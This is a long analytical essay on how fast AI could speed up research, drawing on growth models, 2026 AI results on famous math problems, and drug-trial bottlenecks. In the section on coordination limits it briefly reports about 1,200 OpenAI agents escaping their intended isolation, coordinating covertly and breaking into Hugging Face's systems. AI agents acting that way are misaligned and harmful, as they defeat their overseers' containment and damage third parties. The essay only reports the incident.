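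Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a related conclusion from the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In many models, AI ability rises to infinity by a finite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but the models are meant to describe the approach to it. Ord shows that such growth is impossible with a fixed generation time, however much each generation improves on the last. With training runs of three months or more, a decade allows at most forty generations if each needs a new run. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

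Trammell proposes an experiment to find the point at which adding researchers stops helping much. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. They would measure each group's progress over a fixed period and see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Then they would test whether better coordination tools make larger groups useful. Fixing the period helps distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the increasing difficulty of the problem over time. Past improvements could also provide evidence. If they work independently of each other, researchers could have found them all at once, but if each helps only when the earlier ones are in place, they probably had to come in order.

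In July 2026 Trammell wrote that the question had barely been studied. Two months later, Chan and colleagues did not measure the ceiling either. They do mention an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that large groups of agents can organise themselves, but not how much more 1,200 agents discover than 120. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable.

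### Weak links

Trammell's ceiling would apply even if AI could do every research task. Progress may also stall because AI can do only some tasks. Tasks are *complements* if more of one makes the others more valuable but can't easily replace them. For example, drug candidates are no use without testing, however many there are. The task that is hardest to speed up is then the weak link, which limits how fast the research as a whole can go.

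Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) applies this idea to the automation of invention. Clancy (2026), in *What if we could automate invention?*, uses it to ask whether there is a middle way between growth that slows to a halt and growth that accelerates without limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds on the same approach to model AI research. If AI does a share a of the tasks, with x units of work on each, and people do the rest, with y units on each, research output is

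R = [a × x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For complements, it lies between 0 and 1. At 0, output equals the smaller of x and y. As σ approaches 1, plentiful work on some tasks can make up for almost any shortage elsewhere. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for equipment, σ equals 1, so more thinking can always replace missing laboratories.

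Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of 90% of research tasks but none of the other 10%. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1 / (0.9/x + 0.1/y). Let x and y start at 1, so R is also 1. If x becomes infinite and y stays at 1, R rises to 10. But if the researchers who used to do the automated tasks can all move to the remaining ones, y rises to 10 and R to 100. The table gives the highest possible output for other values of σ, as a multiple of the original.

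| σ | Work on the remaining 10% stays the same | All researchers move to the remaining 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The right-hand column applies to tasks that more people can speed up, such as preparing samples or judging which results to trust. The middle column applies if the remaining task is to wait for an animal to grow old, because nine more researchers can't shorten the wait. So two fields with equally good AI could progress at very different speeds.

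Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for AI research, which allows a 370-fold rise in research output in the right-hand column. With λ at ¾, ten years of research at that level would bring about 109 years of ordinary progress. At a σ of 0.5, they would bring about 78. A century of progress in a decade is thus close to the limit when AI does 90% of the tasks, even if AI thinking is unlimited and every researcher can help with the rest.

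The share of tasks left to humans matters just as much. With σ at 0.5, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 100 to 10,000, so automating the last few tasks would have a much larger effect than automating the first ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. All three can differ between software design and cancer drug research.

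For two technologies that are each forty years away, in fields where AI does 90% and 99% of the work, the formula gives about two and a half years and four weeks, respectively. This assumes free AI thinking, all researchers working on the remaining tasks, and a σ of 0.5. The four-week figure is not believable because the formula leaves out the steps that have to happen in order, which would limit progress long before it became that fast.

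Some evidence suggests that AI research itself has weak links. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that METR found a doubling in Anthropic's overall progress, while staff informally reported a twelvefold rise in researcher productivity. If research tasks simply ran one after another, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold and the rest not at all would roughly double overall progress. People may well overestimate their own productivity, and the company's computing budget was also growing, so these figures can't establish what share of the work actually sped up. But weak links would produce a gap in this direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise expects research output to rise less than people's productivity on their own tasks, because their labour is only part of what research needs.

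The weak link may lie outside the science itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that someone can specify as a task, but he expects people to remain essential for the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but new releases come only moderately faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approvals, agreements to share materials between universities, and peer review, which can each take months or longer.

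Tadepalli's results are more favourable to an explosion, at least in AI research. Using the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, Tadepalli estimates that the human share of AI research is probably shrinking fast enough to sustain an explosion. In 80% of the simulations, the tighter constraint is how quickly software gets more research out of each chip. The simulations produce an explosion 49% of the time, but they leave out a shortage of computing power for experiments. Such a shortage is one of the most likely weak links in AI research, and it has close counterparts in every laboratory science.

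### Science when AI can do every task

The weak links would disappear if AI could eventually do everything that research requires. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this case. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which every kind of work, including physical work, takes only a finite amount of *compute* (computing resources and, where necessary, the energy to run machines). Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work also expands or becomes ever more valuable. For simplicity, the model treats every scientific task as a bottleneck.

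The level of technology Z grows according to

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × G

where G is the output of all scientific tasks together. Each task can use human labour, compute or both. As compute grows, AI takes on every bottleneck, because leaving one to a fixed number of people would hold up all the others. From then on, doubling compute doubles G. If a constant share of compute goes to science, the growth rate of technology settles at g/β, where g is the growth rate of compute. Total output grows faster still, at g/β + g, because compute also does the production work.

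Science speeds up in this model but doesn't explode. If the number of researchers grows at 4% a year and there is no duplication, technology today would grow at 4%/β. The long-run speed-up is then g divided by 4%, whatever β is. According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing capacity rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that rate, science would go about six times as fast as now. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI models is now growing 3.4-fold a year, which would make science go about thirty times as fast. The speed-up in MacAskill and Moorhouse's fivefold scenario levels off near forty for the same reason.

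Restrepo's model produces no explosion because he assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, however advanced technology becomes, and that the amount of compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. Both assumptions rule out the feedback loops that Trammell and Tadepalli study. They may be reasonable for the very long run, but we can infer little from them about the first few years after AGI.

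For those years, the definition of compute matters more. If research needs robots and instruments as well as chips, the slowest-growing of them limits G, and a 3.4-fold yearly rise in chips overstates the speed-up. The model also sets no minimum time for an experiment, so with enough compute, any experiment in the model could finish immediately. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

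### What could raise the limits

Choosing experiments better would reduce the need for equipment. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with human experts on experimental research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It estimates that better taste doubles the research progress from a given amount of computing power with every 4.6 points that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. Using that estimate in the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps AI research accelerating. This suggests that better thinking can partly replace more experiments, at least in AI research. But if laboratories stay the same size, discoveries can come a hundred times faster only if each one needs a hundredth as many experiments. The gains would also have to carry over from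 computer experiments to chemistry and biology. Where each experiment depends on the last, better choices also have to reduce the number of rounds, because halving the experiments within each round saves money but hardly any time.

Simulation can replace some rounds of physical testing. Trammell's factory could improve much faster with an accurate simulator of the production line, because the engineers could test many changes at once. But the simulator has to be accurate for designs that nobody has built, and its makers can check that only against real measurements. Simulation would remove the limit in a field if its predictions were reliable enough for researchers to skip most physical tests. If the predictions only help researchers choose what to test, the final tests still take as long as before.

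AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that the ceiling could jump when AI takes over research. But a single jump would not be enough if research effort keeps multiplying. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could probably train the AIs on a team to think more differently from each other than people do, though today's models are much more alike than people are. The proposed NanoGPT experiment would test directly whether a thousand agents make clearly more progress in a week than a hundred, and ten thousand clearly more than a thousand.

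New tools are the most general answer to this limit, because they can increase how much useful work researchers can do at once. Better robots, for instance, might let engineers rebuild a whole factory in a fraction of the time. But the usual forecast holds only if tools improve as quickly as research effort grows, and each tool helps only once it works. If a new testing rig takes a year to build, and its design depends on results from the previous rig, only ten can be built in a decade. To keep up with research effort that grows fivefold a year, each rig would have to let researchers do five times as much useful work at once as the one before. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that past growth rates alone can't establish that it will happen, let alone when.

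## Mathematics and computer science

Mathematicians need almost no equipment and don't have to wait for anything to grow, cool or age. Their waiting time, W in the formula (T − W) / S + W, is therefore close to zero, so extra thinking should shorten nearly the whole delay. If AI research labour speeds up any science, the effect should appear first in mathematics, as it did in 2026.

### Six old problems

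| Problem | Open since | Settled in 2026 | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | 80 years |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | 1939 | July | 87 years |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 2000, as a prize problem | September | 26 years |
| 3SUM hypothesis | 1995 | October | 31 years |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | about 2010 | October | about 16 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | 167 years |

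The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a suitably scaled square grid. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model proved that some arrangements do, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

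The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a counterexample. Anyone can check it by multiplying out one determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this check takes very little time, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

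The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version of the problem asks what can happen when the forces on the fluid are smooth. An internal OpenAI model proved that the equations can break down even under smooth forces. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

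The two hypotheses from computer science set limits on how fast any algorithm could solve a particular problem. The 3SUM hypothesis concerns checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and the hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The other hypothesis held that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, a problem whose usual method dates from 1962. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

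### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood family. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is always close. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

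The first attempt came in August, when a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026). By October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros within a narrower strip around the line. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts worked through that proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

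On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. In his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument.

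Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, but they don't need to read the whole proof, because the statement takes only a few lines and Lean can list the assumptions. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its main library, endorsed the proof the next day.

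Nobody yet understands the proof in the ordinary sense. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At ten pages a day, a referee would need 68 years to read it. Refereeing used to be one of the few slow steps in mathematics. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees would only say they were 99% certain it was correct, and a full formal check took until 2014.

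### Coincidence or common cause

Six problems from geometry, algebra, fluid mechanics, algorithms and number theory were solved within about six months. A shared bottleneck would produce this pattern. If each problem mainly needed more skilled searching through known ideas, a model that could supply it would solve old and new problems at about the same time. The oldest of the six was solved last, weeks after the youngest.

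But people tend to write about the problems that get solved, and mathematics has many famous problems. Suppose that 200 open problems are about as famous as these, and that mathematicians ordinarily settle 1% of them each year. They would then settle one every six months on average, and five or more in only about one in 270 six-month periods. (The count is five because a single paper refuted both computer science hypotheses.) If there were 1,000 such problems, however, they would settle five every six months on average.

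A list of problems chosen before the results avoids this difficulty. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. People solved one of the seven in the next 26 years, and then AI helped to solve two in under three months. At the earlier rate, the chance of two or more solutions in any given three months is roughly 1 in 20,000. The choice of this test also predates the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems.

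The cluster is real, but successes alone don't show how often AI fails, because companies choose which results to announce and when. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues recorded failures as well as successes when they tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months. AlphaEvolve is older than the models behind the 2026 results, so its success rate is weak evidence of theirs.

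The ease of checking answers matters more for other fields. All six problems were stated exactly, and people or computers could check a proposed answer with far less effort than it took to find one. Developers can train models on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers, and a model can make thousands of attempts without wasting anyone's time. The bottleneck that AI overcame was therefore the search for answers to questions people had already stated precisely, which is narrower than thinking in general.

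In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that finding the questions is often half of the work or more. The statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so a machine that proved one every microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Opening a new field is harder still. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. A faster prover would not have shortened that delay. Ord finds very little evidence that current AI can do this kind of work, but accepts that it may quickly learn to.

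### From a proof to a technology

The new algorithms show how far a theorem can be from a useful product. Lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by n^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new method to halve the work. Theorists had good reason to be astonished, since they had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. But this proof won't make route planners faster. A later improvement might, and the hypotheses are no longer a reason not to look for one.

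A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may change engineering even less, because engineers have not needed one. Such a proof can confirm that a method people already trust is correct. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers that is certain to be correct if a more general form of the hypothesis holds. Cryptographic software instead uses a randomised version, whose chance of error is negligible.

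Among the technologies that could follow an intelligence explosion, software has the shortest path from idea to use. Results in computing can become software almost immediately, because the finished program is itself the product. In November OpenAI reported that an autonomous system had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. It also wrote patches for them. People still have to review and install the patches, but they don't have to build a factory to produce them.

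It is now less clear what counts as progress in mathematics itself. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes the start of a massive explosion of output, then tells a story, not meant as a prediction, in which mathematical progress stalls although AI has become superhuman at the subject. The 250,000 pages show how this could happen if progress means that people understand more. This matters less for later technologies, because a machine can use a theorem that nobody understands.

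### Patel's change of forecast

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the results in mathematics are a preview of what will happen to AI research. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

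Part of the reason is the pace of progress. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The other part is that steady work on well-defined problems is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly because of the theories they might inspire, so proving conjectures one after another covers only part of the subject. AI companies mostly want a training method that measurably works better, whether or not anyone can explain why.

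Patel also thinks that past advances in AI often combined existing ideas. The researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before its publication in 2017. If so, persistence and wide knowledge could produce much further progress. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as evidence that AI has begun to do such research.

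Patel answers Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. That is true, but someone had already posed the problem. Cindy Wu addresses this step in a reply to Patel on X, arguing that before a system can improve a score, someone has to turn a vague goal into a score the system cannot game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers could also measure how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel and the student Jerry Han also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first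 stage of training than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

This answers Wu for the first stage of training, but only partly for the later stages. Accuracy at predicting text has guided much of the progress in language models, but it does not measure whether a model can plan a year of chemistry research. The video game test would work until developers trained their models on thousands of games.

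Other forecasters draw weaker conclusions from the same year. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years. This would make experiments much easier but would not make the models very different in nature. Good ideas would then be worth more than good execution. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

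### Uneven progress in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that AI has taken over the company's own research unevenly. In October its agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

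Suppose a project is half monitoring and half work on the code, and people do whatever the agents fail to finish. If failed attempts take no time, people's work on monitoring falls to 21% of what it was, nearly a fivefold reduction, but their work on the code falls only to 75%. Overall they still do 48% of the original work, so the project goes about twice as fast. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI describes people as still central to AI development.

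Choosing experiments is a different skill from carrying them out. For *TasteVal*, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the experts' best attempt on each problem as the standard.

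Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching the expert's result in about 17 hours of computing instead of 40. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate of sixteenfold a year. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, or about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of acceleration. A forecast based on the efficiency trend could therefore be far too optimistic about a technology that needs results beyond what experts can already achieve.

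The study also gives some evidence on Wu's objection. In four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. Efficiency fell by about half for Opus 5.0 and by 60% for the older Opus 4.5. Neither fall is statistically significant with only four problems, but both are in the direction Wu would expect. The two models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that having to define the measure slows improvement from one model to the next.

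None of the 540 final submissions that the study classified contained a component that did not already exist in the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result is not clear support for Ord. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to help. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

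Models did worse at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Nobody can score these choices automatically, so it is harder to train models to make them well.

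Unlike mathematical proof, AI research needs experiments as well as thinking, so its speed depends partly on how many experiments thinking can replace. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study, based on descriptions of each one. The best predictions closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a range of late 2029 to the end of 2031. Researchers could then skip many routine experiments. But most of the work in the study adjusted or combined known methods, and the results of a truly new method are probably harder to predict.

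## New medicines

Drug developers have to test a new medicine in people, who take months or years to recover, decline or show side effects, whereas a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything in the outside world. Governments also require human trials before anyone can sell the drug. Most of the delay in medicine therefore comes from biology and regulation, and extra thinking may do little to shorten it.

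### From target to approval

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best candidates in cells and animals, then in people. Phase I trials test safety and dose in a small group, Phase II trials test for an effect in patients, and Phase III trials test whether that effect holds in a larger group of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

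*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval, for 2011 to 2020. The work before Phase I typically takes about four more years. In the table below, the success rates for the first two stages come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The other rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023.

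| Stage | Typical years | Projects that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 51% | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Preclinical tests | 1 | 69% | Laboratory work, mostly on cells and animals |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 47% | Recruiting and observing volunteers |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 28% | Recruiting patients and waiting for them to respond |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 55% | The same, with more patients |
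| Review | 1.3 | 92% | Thinking, under fixed procedures |

The whole process takes 14.5 years, and about one project in 43 succeeds.

Suppose thinking takes up half of discovery, a quarter of each of the next four stages (for planning, analysis and writing up) and all of the review. These shares are guesses, and probably too high. With them, even infinitely fast thinking would save only a little over five years and leave about 9.2, so a drug would reach patients 1.6 times as fast. If simulations also became good enough to replace the laboratory and animal work, 6.9 years of trials would remain.

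Only part of those 6.9 years is needed to see how drugs affect the body. In 2025, the median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). Contracts, permits and the gaps between trials add more time. People could shorten these delays by organising trials differently or changing the rules. In Australia, for example, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them, without a separate review by the regulator. Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) reports, from informal interviews, that patients there receive their first doses in about half the time it takes in the United States.

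### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He describes this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He imagines it doing nearly everything biologists do, including directing experiments, rather than serving as a tool for analysing their data.

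Amodei claims that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are general tools, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talent could produce them at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made years earlier, and most don't depend on each other, so AI could work on hundreds at once.

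CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences behind it in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Part of that delay came from a lack of data. Researchers needed databases of virus genomes to discover, in 2005, that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses. More thinking in 1990 would therefore have saved less time than the 25-year delay suggests.

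Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first, but he expects AI to get around many of them later, for instance by replacing animal experiments with laboratory tests. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, but open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. Both views can be right only if progress starts slowly and later exceeds a century's worth per year.

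In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty doubts that biologists can supply enough experiments and data. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment.

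Some of these delays depend on the choice of tools. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, but McCarty mentions a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes, so switching would roughly halve the wait for cells to grow. This supports Amodei's view that AI can get around some limits. But developing each replacement still takes experiments at the old speed.

A LessWrong commenter in the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* makes the opposite objection. Amodei seems to assume that AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best people for five to ten years, and the commenter sees no reason why it should. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, saying that AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people expect because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. That seems right for the stages in the table. Much smarter AI might choose better drugs and need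 fewer trials, but it could not make a patient respond sooner to the same drug.

### Better drugs and faster trials

Amodei blames weak drugs for much of the slowness of trials. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a large study can distinguish that from chance. Suppose half of patients die within a year without treatment. A trial with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm) needs about 3,100 patients to show that a drug lowers that share to 45%, but only about 35 to show that a drug lowers it to 10%.

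Thirty-five patients would be too few to reveal much about safety, though. A trial must give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Regulators may accept that uncertainty in a drug for a deadly disease, but probably not in a pill that healthy people would take for decades.

Amodei's example of fast approval is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which took nine months. Those trials were unusual because so many people were catching the disease that enough cases built up within months, and because governments gave the vaccines priority over almost everything else. Ordinary fast tracks save less time. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs with accelerated approval finish clinical development about three years sooner, and those that regulators designate as breakthroughs finish about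 1.3 years sooner.

Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. At the 6.7% success rate Norstella reports, about 15 drugs enter human trials for each one that reaches the market. If AI raised the rate to 50%, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield more than seven times as many medicines, but none would necessarily arrive sooner. Teslo also doubts that AI can reach such a rate without much more data from people, which would have to come from the same slow trials.

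Drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile, are slow and expensive to test even though researchers have a rat model that predicts unusually well which ones will work. About 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, and better drug candidates would not make them happen sooner, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

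Slow trials can also discourage investment, because patents run out while companies wait. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators often approve blood cancer drugs based on early signs of success rather than survival, so the trials are shorter. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes drug design cheap but leaves trials slow, money may go to diseases with the shortest trials rather than those that do the most harm.

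How long trials take largely determines whether a century of new medicines could arrive in a decade. Suppose medicines keep arriving at the ordinary rate until the first AI-designed ones are ready. If those take one year, as Amodei thinks possible for drugs that work very well, medicines would have to arrive 11 times as fast as usual for the remaining nine years. If they take 6.9 years, the required rate rises to 30 times the usual one, and if they take 9.2 years, to more than 110 times. A century of biological knowledge in a decade is easier to believe, because a laboratory discovery counts as knowledge before any patient benefits.

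One reader replied to Teslo on Asimov Press that today's slow trials hardly matter in a scenario where a century of progress happens in five to ten years. For medicines, at least, this reply assumes that slow trials wouldn't prevent such rapid progress, which is the point in dispute.

### Evidence from 2026

AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins to bind to chosen targets in a 48-hour run, work that usually takes weeks or months, and succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. But no such gain is visible yet across the industry. The median time from first human trial to approval fell to 8.9 years in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This is weak evidence against Amodei's view, because most drugs that finished in 2025 entered trials long before today's AI existed.

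Success rates give an earlier signal. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of drugs from small companies using AI passed Phase I, a much higher rate than at comparable companies. In Phase II, their success rate was no better. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because most of these companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. That can make a drug safer, but Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Replacing the 47% Phase I success rate in the table with 75% would raise the chance of approval from 6.7% to about 10.6%, but would not save any time.

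Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI systems at Insilico Medicine identified its target and designed the molecule. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that the developers found the drug in 18 months and finished the first safety trials 30 months after they began looking for a target. Those steps take more than six years according to the typical figures in the table.

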